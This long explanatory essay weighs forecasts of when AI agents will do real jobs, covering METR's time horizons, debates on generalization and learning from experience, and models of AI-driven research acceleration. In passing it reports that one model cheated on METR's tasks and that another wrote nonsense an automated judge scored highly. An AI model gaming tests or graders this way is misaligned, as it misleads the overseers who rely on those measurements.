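Karpathy thought programming would be the first field to change. Code is text, which language models handle best, and programmers already have tools that show exactly what an edit changed. Nobody has built the equivalent for slides, so people can't easily check an agent's changes to a presentation. Patel doubted that this was the whole explanation, since models were also poor at some purely text-based tasks, such as choosing clips from a transcript.

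In December 2025, two months after the interview, Karpathy posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By March 2026 he was handing most of his coding to agents, though he had told Patel that autocomplete suited him best. On May 19 he joined Anthropic and said that the next few years would be especially important for language models. Caixin's *【商圈】超级科技网红卡帕希* (2026) interpreted the move as a wish to be at the front of the age of agents.

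In June Karpathy praised Claude Tag, which is closer to his idea of an agent than the coding tools of 2025 were. It puts Anthropic's model into a team's chat channels. When a colleague mentions it by name, it reads the discussion, divides up the task and keeps working. According to Wallstreetcn's *卡帕西删除Anthropic简介，入职68天疑似已离职*, Karpathy called this the third major redesign of how people use language models, after the chat window and the personal agent. He worked for Anthropic by then, and some of his followers complained that he had become a company man.

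In late July Karpathy removed Anthropic from his X profile, and users spread a rumor that he had resigned. He denied it and joked that a real departure would come with a ten-paragraph essay. He had changed how he worked and whom he worked for, but neither change means he has withdrawn his ten-year estimate. A programmer can give most of the coding to agents and still decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it.

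Anthropic has gone further in the same direction. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reports, citing a securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

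These figures measure the amount of code, so they do not show that the company finishes 45 times as much software. Karpathy complained about agents' work on nanochat partly because they wrote more code than the job needed. But the figures do show that a leading developer trusts agents with most of its programming under supervision. Since this happened less than a year after Karpathy called agents unhelpful for original code, a decade was much too long an estimate for coding agents.

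### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of progress in agents, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with a required success rate of 50%, while the forecasting panel used 80%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

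METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates success to the length of the task. In simplified form,

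P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the result is one half.

The horizon has grown very fast. Kwa and colleagues found that it had been doubling about every seven months, and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, Cotra considered that much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported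 that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a human about one work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

The exact lengths are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks then in use took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that longer measurements were unreliable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR could not give a dependable figure because the model cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

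*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with more allowance for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but the November report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is partly about how hard measurement has become.

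### Nines on the METR trend

Karpathy's standard for an agent is far higher than a 50% success rate. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures put b at about 0.81, which can be used to estimate how long the march of nines would take.

When success is likely, the chance of failure is close to (t/h)<sup>b</sup>. Making failures ten times rarer on a task of fixed length then requires a horizon about 17 times longer, or roughly four doublings. At seven months per doubling, each additional nine of reliability takes about 29 months, close to the rate Karpathy remembers from Tesla. At 3.6 months per doubling, it takes about 15 months. The table applies this to a task of 2 hours 17 minutes, which GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing in August 2025.

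| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 tasks | If the horizon doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Late 2027 | Late 2026 |
| 99% | 10 | 2030 | Early 2028 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2032 | 2029 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 2035 | 2030 |

Karpathy's decade is about right for an agent that almost never fails at a two-hour software task if progress continues at the older rate, but about five years too long at the recent rate. The 80% horizon has risen faster than either rate, from 25 minutes for GPT-5 to 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model in May 2026, although METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements.

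The calculation extends the curve well beyond what anyone has measured. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the curve is too simple even within the measured range. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty climbs steadily. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

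Failures also cluster on particular tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knows which tasks an agent fails at can avoid assigning them, and will see better reliability than its average. But someone hiring an employee wants to hand over the whole job, including the tasks the agent always fails at.

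### Software agents and employees

METR itself warns against treating a long horizon as evidence that AI can do a job. Its tasks come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The people it times know nothing about the project beforehand, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the code and the customers. Most jobs also involve other people and work that no program can grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

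The November 2026 update included more direct tests of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work, where success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to appear. This fits Karpathy's complaint about the single final reward, which is least informative in those cases.

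Data from AI companies suggest a large gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, based on benchmark scores, with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal figures of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

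The comparison is rough, because METR had not measured the benchmark horizons directly and Naam estimated them from a general index of capability. Naam also discusses the objections that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both. Even if the true gap were a tenth as large, an agent that reliably finished an hour's work on a benchmark would manage less than 20 minutes of real work.

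The research group Epoch AI ran a test close to Karpathy's question about hiring. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results against what the group expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. The tasks came from one small research organization with demanding standards, and an employer such as a call center might have been satisfied much sooner.

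## The view that a way of learning is still missing

New employees often contribute little at first and become useful over several months, as they learn how the company works and what its customers want. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so apart from any notes, it is the same on its hundredth day at a company as on its first. Ilya Sutskever, Richard Sutton and François Chollet all doubt that more computing power alone will fix this, but they disagree about what is missing. Sutskever is concerned with how well models apply what they have learned to new situations, Sutton with what they learn from, and Chollet with how much knowledge and practice they need.

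### Sutskever on generalization

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, where he was chief scientist and worked on the GPT models. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which means they do much worse on cases that differ from their training data. He called this the most fundamental problem.

Sutskever was puzzled that a model could do very well on hard programming tests and still repeat mistakes in ordinary work. For example, when a user asks it to fix a bug, it may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user complains. He suspects that developers contribute to the mismatch. They did not have to choose data for pretraining, because they used all the text they could get, but they must choose which tasks to build for reinforcement learning. He thinks they take inspiration from the benchmarks on which they want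 the next model to do well. If models generalize badly, this training mostly improves their test results rather than their programming in general.

Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agrees that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every problem they can find and then generate more problems.

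People also need fewer examples than models do to learn, which researchers call better sample efficiency. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 110 million words by the age of 15, or roughly 150 million tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has seen more than 100,000 times as much text. LeCun's argument about children counts against this, since by his figures sight alone gives a four-year-old as much data as the largest models get from text. Sutskever's partial answer is that a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety, yet can already recognize cars well enough to drive.

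Evolution may explain that ability, because seeing and moving mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But programming is recent, and people still learn it well. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning as well as useful built-in knowledge, and that a machine could have such a method too. The inference is reasonable, although programming may draw on older abilities such as planning. It also doesn't show how hard the method is to copy. Sutskever allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make copying the method harder.

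He calls the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because adding data and computing power to pretraining gave a dependable return, whereas research might give none. But the data will run out, and he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform the results, so he expects progress to depend on new ideas again. Testing those ideas does not necessarily require the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks, ran on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64.

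Sutskever expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", while still earning companies enormous revenue. He estimates that a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, is 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. He describes it as a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor through practice. Patel pointed out that copies of the system could learn different jobs and pool what they learned, which people can't do. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible.

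The early end of his range is close to Hassabis's date, and even the late end is before the expert panel's median of 2050. METR's time horizon kept growing quickly in the year after the interview, so the stall he predicted has not yet appeared in that measure. This is weak evidence against him because he gave no date for the stall.

### What Safe Superintelligence has released

Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions about the missing method but could not discuss them, because companies no longer share such ideas freely. He is pursuing his ideas at Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he co-founded in 2024 and whose only intended product is a safe superintelligence.

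In July 2026, NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors used for AI, announced that it had invested in SSI and would help increase SSI's computing power about tenfold (NVIDIA, 2026). Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". NVIDIA had seen some of that research before it invested, so its decision is some evidence for his claim, but it also gains a customer for its computers.

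SSI had released no model, product, paper or demonstration by November 14, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026). FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) estimates that SSI has raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people.

In August, SSI investor Gavin Baker said that the company's first language model would appear by early the next week, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The article also repeated speculation that the model could change its own weights while reading a document. No such model appeared, and after further rumors in October, there was still nothing to test. FutureSearch puts the chance that SSI shows anything in 2026 at 3%, and the chance of a public release before 2029 at 60%.

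### Sutton on learning from experience

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, makes a more radical objection. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models learn what a person would say, which is different from learning what will happen. Patel replied that a model, if asked, will predict how a user is likely to respond. Sutton answered that this was not a prediction "in the substantive sense", because the model does not change if the user responds differently.

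He also thinks that language models lack a goal. He does not count predicting the next token as one, because the prediction does not influence which token comes. In his view, a system without a goal cannot tell a right action from a wrong one, and so cannot check what it has learned. This describes pretraining fairly, but developers now add reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Patel gave the example of models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system could have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics means working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

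In Sutton's alternative, an agent learns from a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards for as long as it runs, with no separate training phase. The agent needs a sense of its present situation, a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, and a world model, which Sutton calls a transition model.

The value function lets the agent learn before the final result is known. At each step the agent calculates how much better or worse things went than it expected. Leaving out the usual discount on later rewards,

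error = reward now + new estimate − old estimate

Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, captures a piece, and raises the estimate to 70%. It has received no reward yet, but the change in its estimate gives an error of +0.2, so training immediately makes the capture more likely. Sutton helped develop this method, called temporal-difference learning. If the estimates are good, it is one answer to Karpathy's complaint that reinforcement learning gets a single number from a long piece of work. Sutskever also expects value functions, which produce such estimates, to speed up training, but he thinks systems could learn the same things without them.

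A reward would still provide too little information to learn a whole job from. Sutton says most knowledge would come from seeing what follows each action, and would go into the weights. He thinks developers cannot supply this knowledge in advance because the world is too big and every workplace has its own people and habits.

In April 2025 Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, proposed a similar program in the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents to learn over months or years, and to be rewarded for measured results, such as a user's heart rate or exam scores, instead of a person's opinion of an answer. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced 100 million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof supports the case for learning from experience,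 but it was built on a pretrained language model, which Sutton considers the wrong place to start.

Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Patel thinks children imitate adults. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples to copy, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that hunting a seal in the Arctic takes too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He may be right that it is small, but most of the work companies want AI to do depends on knowledge people pass on to each other, which is where imitation is most useful.

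### Two readings of the Bitter Lesson

Both sides of this dispute cite Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could take advantage of more computing power, mainly search and learning, had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on researchers' knowledge of a subject. Supporters of language models see them as the latest example, because a simple training method kept producing better models as companies added computing power.

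Sutton told Patel that language models are also a way of building in a lot of human knowledge, and that the supply of that knowledge is limited. He expects systems that gather their own data to overtake language models. He cites Go as a precedent. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and its successor AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, was stronger.

Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle. In practice, he said, researchers get attached to the approach based on human knowledge and lose to those using methods that scale better. He said he was speculating about the reason, and he called the Bitter Lesson an observation about one period that need not hold for the next 70 years.

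Go is also an unusually favorable case. A computer can easily simulate millions of games, and the rules determine who won. An office job has no such simulator, and an agent that started with random actions would almost never do anything worth rewarding. Karpathy's web agent, built before developers could start from language models, had this problem. So far the evidence favors Patel's order of work, although it doesn't show that language models will remain the best starting point.

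### Chollet on intelligence as efficient learning

An agent could learn entirely from its own experience and still learn very slowly. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to master chess, while a person who plays ten games a day for 50 years plays fewer than 200,000. This slowness would not concern Sutton much, but it matters a great deal to Chollet, who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks.

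In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of

(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

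The difficulty is high when a task requires much that the training did not cover. If Sutskever's two students reach the same skill and prior knowledge is ignored, the formula scores the one who practiced for 100 hours 100 times as high as the one who practiced for 10,000. If each began with knowledge worth 1,000 hours of practice, the totals are 1,100 and 11,000 hours, and the ratio falls to ten.

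Comparing people with machines therefore depends heavily on how much prior knowledge each has, and nobody knows how to measure that well. Chollet's full definition uses the length of the shortest programs that would solve each task, and no general procedure can compute those lengths. He intended the definition partly as a guide to designing tests, and he tried to apply it in his ARC puzzles, which give only a few examples of each new rule.

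The definition describes an ability to learn, so it does not determine how useful a system is. An employer does not care whether an agent needed a thousand examples or a billion to learn bookkeeping. But someone has to supply those examples, so learning efficiency matters most where few exist, as in a new field of research or a company with unusual procedures.

Chollet blamed OpenAI in particular for the delay of five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet notes in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026). He complained that laboratories stopped publishing their best research and that language models drew attention from everything else. Sutskever, who was at OpenAI for most of that period, now makes a similar complaint about scaling, which he told Patel "sucked out all the air in the room". Chollet has nevertheless become more optimistic. During 2025 he shortened his estimate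 for AGI from about ten years to about five, or roughly 2030, which is earlier than Karpathy's date.

He co-founded Ndea to work on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains a few examples. A short program that fits all of them has a good chance of fitting the next case too, so the method can learn from very little data. The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 50 possible operations at each step, there are about 100 quadrillion programs of ten steps. Ndea plans to use neural networks to narrow the search. If a network could reduce the choice to three operations at each step, only 59,049 programs would remain. Coding agents already do something related when they write a program, test it and revise it, so the approach may improve language models instead of replacing them.

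### Learning without changing the weights

Some researchers think current systems can already make up for much of what is missing. A model can learn from its context, the text it is currently processing. Patel pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem will often detect that its approach is wrong and try another. The same ability lets it learn a company's rules from a manual. But what it learns this way lasts only as long as the text stays in the context, and long contexts are expensive to run.

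Written notes last longer. An agent can record that a client dislikes phone calls and read the note before its next task. Such notes cover many of the workplace details that Sutton says no developer could supply in advance. They are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words, such as driving, and an agent with thousands of notes also has to find the right one.

Changing the weights after deployment would avoid these limits, but new training tends to damage old knowledge, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton cites it as proof that neural networks generalize badly. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught a model new facts and then tested it on general knowledge it already had. Its score fell by 89% when they adjusted all its weights, and by 71% with a common method that trains a small set of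 extra weights. When they changed only the stored entries most relevant to the new facts, it fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. This is a large improvement, but learning facts is easier than learning a job, and an agent that lost a tenth of its knowledge with every update would soon lose most of it.

Another experiment comes close to what the rumors attributed to SSI. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, published at the end of 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues had a model with 3 billion weights keep training on a text as it read. Its predictions improved with longer texts as much as a standard model's did, and it was 2.7 times as fast on a text of 128,000 tokens. But it was much worse at finding an exact detail in a long text, because the weights store a summary. It also started over with each new text, so it did not build up experience across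 tasks.

Sample efficiency has improved too, at least in narrow tests. In a test of matching texts with images, Balestriero and LeCun's text JEPA needed about a fortieth as many samples as next-token prediction. That fortyfold improvement would close only a small part of a gap of 100,000 to one, and matching texts with images falls far short of learning a skill.

### Training on more kinds of tasks

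Developers could also try to reduce the need for good generalization. If learning to win programming contests does not make a model a better programmer in general, they can add other kinds of programming to its training, then accounting, then law. Patel described this option to Sutskever, but asked why so much separate training should be needed. A person who joins a research team learns its way of thinking from conversations and shared code, without a scored exercise for each part of the job.

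The results of 2026 partly support both sides. Agents improved quickly at software, probably in large part because they were trained on many tasks with checkable results. But Naam found a gap between performance on benchmarks and on two companies' own research tasks. Sutskever described this kind of gap, which is hard to explain if training on one set of tasks carries over well to similar work. Training in more environments may narrow it, but if Sutton is right about the size of the world, there will always be jobs that nobody thought to include.

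Finally, AI systems that do research might find the missing method themselves. Sutskever says that an idea as important as the transformer took only 64 processors to test, and a large company could now run thousands of such experiments at once, so such a discovery is more plausible. But the AI would still have to think of ideas worth testing, and Sutskever believes there are already fewer good ideas than companies looking for them.

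## The view that compute and data will slow automated AI research

Erdil thinks language models are powerful and improving fast, as his forecasts for 2027 show. But he doubts that AI able to do AI research would suddenly speed up AI progress on the computers companies already have. He told Patel in their November 2026 discussion that he differed from Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly in how much he believed in this kind of "software-only singularity".

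He described it as a feedback loop. A company has a fixed pool of computing power (compute) and a roughly fixed amount of data, leaving aside synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Better AI uses these resources more efficiently for AI research, which produces still better AI. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it runs out, and the company might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify much confidence and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

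If the feedback loop from automated AI research is weak, progress will keep depending on how fast companies can add chips and data, which fits Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation. An early runaway is also compatible with that median, because it is part of the 50% chance he gives to full automation by 2040.

### Returns to research

Each improvement to AI software speeds up later research, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a simple economic model to work out which effect wins. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, the time per doubling changes as follows:

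1. To double software efficiency, researchers must multiply their cumulative effort by 2<sup>1/r</sup>.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much new effort as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the same computers do research twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the one before.

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

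| r | Length of the first three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |
| 1.07 | 12, 11.5, 11 | 8.2 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years |

Even with r at 2, the first six doublings take three years, and the next ten take only five months. That is about the pace Erdil described, if one doubling a year counts as normal. Eth and Davidson expect that a company with fully automated research could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. The first doubling might then take much less than a year, and every later doubling would be proportionally shorter.

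Economists can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled every year while effort doubled every two years, r would be 2. Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1. They measure effort by the number of human researchers, but those researchers also got more chips for their experiments. If the extra chips produced some of the improvement, Eth and Davidson's estimate of r is too high because it attributes all of the improvement to the researchers.

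Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a second condition. AI must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and it must also do each task with less compute. If AI only became more efficient, people would still have to do the remaining tasks, which would hold up the research. If it only became able to do more tasks, the company would have to spread the same chips over all of them.

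The tasks that only people can do set a ceiling on research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labor can multiply research output by at most

(1 − α)<sup>−1/(1 − σ)</sup>

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling is about double the human output when AI can do a quarter of the tasks, six times when it can do half, and 370 times when it can do 90%. Most of the acceleration would therefore come late, as AI took over the last few kinds of work.

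Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency, which corresponds to r, at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the return on the range of tasks at 3.45. A runaway requires both to be above 1. In simulations that draw each input at random from its plausible range, a runaway occurs 49% of the time. That share rises from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the speed of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

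Tadepalli's 49% is the chance that a runaway ever happens, and the model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute needed for experiments and for training new models. It is therefore not a rebuttal of Erdil's 10–20%.

### Experiments and training time

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. More automated researchers would produce more ideas, but the company would have no more chips to test them on. One common formula for this is

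speed of research = labor<sup>a</sup> × experiment compute<sup>1 − a</sup>

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which a is 0.55. Doubling the labor while compute stays fixed makes research only 46% faster. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2<sup>1/r − a</sup> times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r is above 1.8, instead of above 1. With r at 2, the first three doublings take 12, 11.6 and 11.2 months, and ten take 8.6 years instead of 3.3. With r at 1.07, the first three take 12, 15.7 and 20.5 months, so progress slows down instead of speeding up.

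Eth and Davidson think there may be a way around this obstacle. In the past, better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If every doubling of software efficiency also halved the compute needed for a useful experiment, AI labor and the number of experiments would grow together, and r would again only need to be above 1.

Whether this works depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman discusses methods that help only at large scale, such as the transformer and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each token. Sutskever's point that the original transformer experiments needed at most 64 processors suggests that small tests can reveal an important idea. But a small test may not reveal how much an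 idea will help a model thousands of times larger, and an automated researcher that can run only small tests might discard a good idea.

Time is another limit, because training a new model can take months. Suppose that r is 2 and the first doubling takes nine months of research and three months of training. If training always takes three months, the first three doublings take 12, 9.4 and 7.5 months, and none can take less than three. Ten doublings take five years, instead of the 3.3 years they would take if training time shrank at the same rate as research time. Progress still accelerates, but ten years of progress can never happen in six months. Companies could avoid this limit by shortening their training runs as algorithms improve, which Eth and Davidson consider plausible.

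### Data from the real world

The same calculation applies to data that takes time to collect. An agent that has to learn how customers respond to a service over three months cannot get the answer sooner by thinking faster. In Erdil's description of the loop, synthetic data can grow without limit, but other data cannot.

In his reply to critics, Patel reports a study he paid for, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. This supports Erdil less than it might seem to, because Patel found that the datasets had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating synthetic data. Machine learning researchers do this work without being experts in the subjects the text covers, so AI that could do their job could also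 improve data.

That answer is good for pretraining text but less convincing for skills nobody has recorded, such as how an experienced manager handles a particular team. Kokotajlo told Patel that weaknesses such as the need for so much data would "melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerated, and that AI would then learn flexibly from all kinds of experience. He may be right about the later stages, but his argument depends on research accelerating a great deal before anyone solves the data problem.

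### Why Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030

Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But by November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He also expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

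He changed his mind mostly because of the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. He thinks AI systems are even better suited to AI research. Mathematicians want to understand new concepts as well as settle conjectures, and Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that there is little evidence so far of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can use a method without knowing why it works.

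Patel also thinks many advances in AI come from persistence and from combining existing ideas, which current models do well. He cites an argument by Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier because researchers had already identified its central mechanism, attention.

Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answered, objected that most of the work is defining a good measure of progress. A system can score higher on a bad measure without becoming more capable, as when a model learned to write nonsense that an automated judge rated highly. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training and how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. He added that methods developed for one task tend to work on others, since researchers invented the transformer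 for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and both proved useful for much else.

Patel says current models are worse than people at almost everything, including editing his videos. But he argues that AI only has to become very good at machine learning research, because it would then make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that progress would fix its other weaknesses.

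The comparison with mathematics is weakest on how much compute it takes to check an idea. A program can verify a proof without training anything, so a company can let its models try thousands of approaches with relatively little compute. To check a new training method, it has to train at least one model, and perhaps a large one. Success in checkable fields is therefore good evidence that AI will have useful research ideas, but not that a company could test them quickly enough to produce runaway improvement.

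Owen and Bye (2026) tested something close to Patel's claim in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked recent models to find a training method to match one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The models ran their own experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement reported in the paper. These early results compare AI with only one human method, so they are weak evidence about research in general. But success in mathematics had not yet led to success in discovering training methods.

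### What the companies have measured

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures who led the work, so it cannot show how much faster the company's models improved as a result.

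METR looked for that speed-up directly. Its staff studied Anthropic's progress between August 12 and October 29, with a combined effort of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

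METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

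When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR also noted that models were approaching the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

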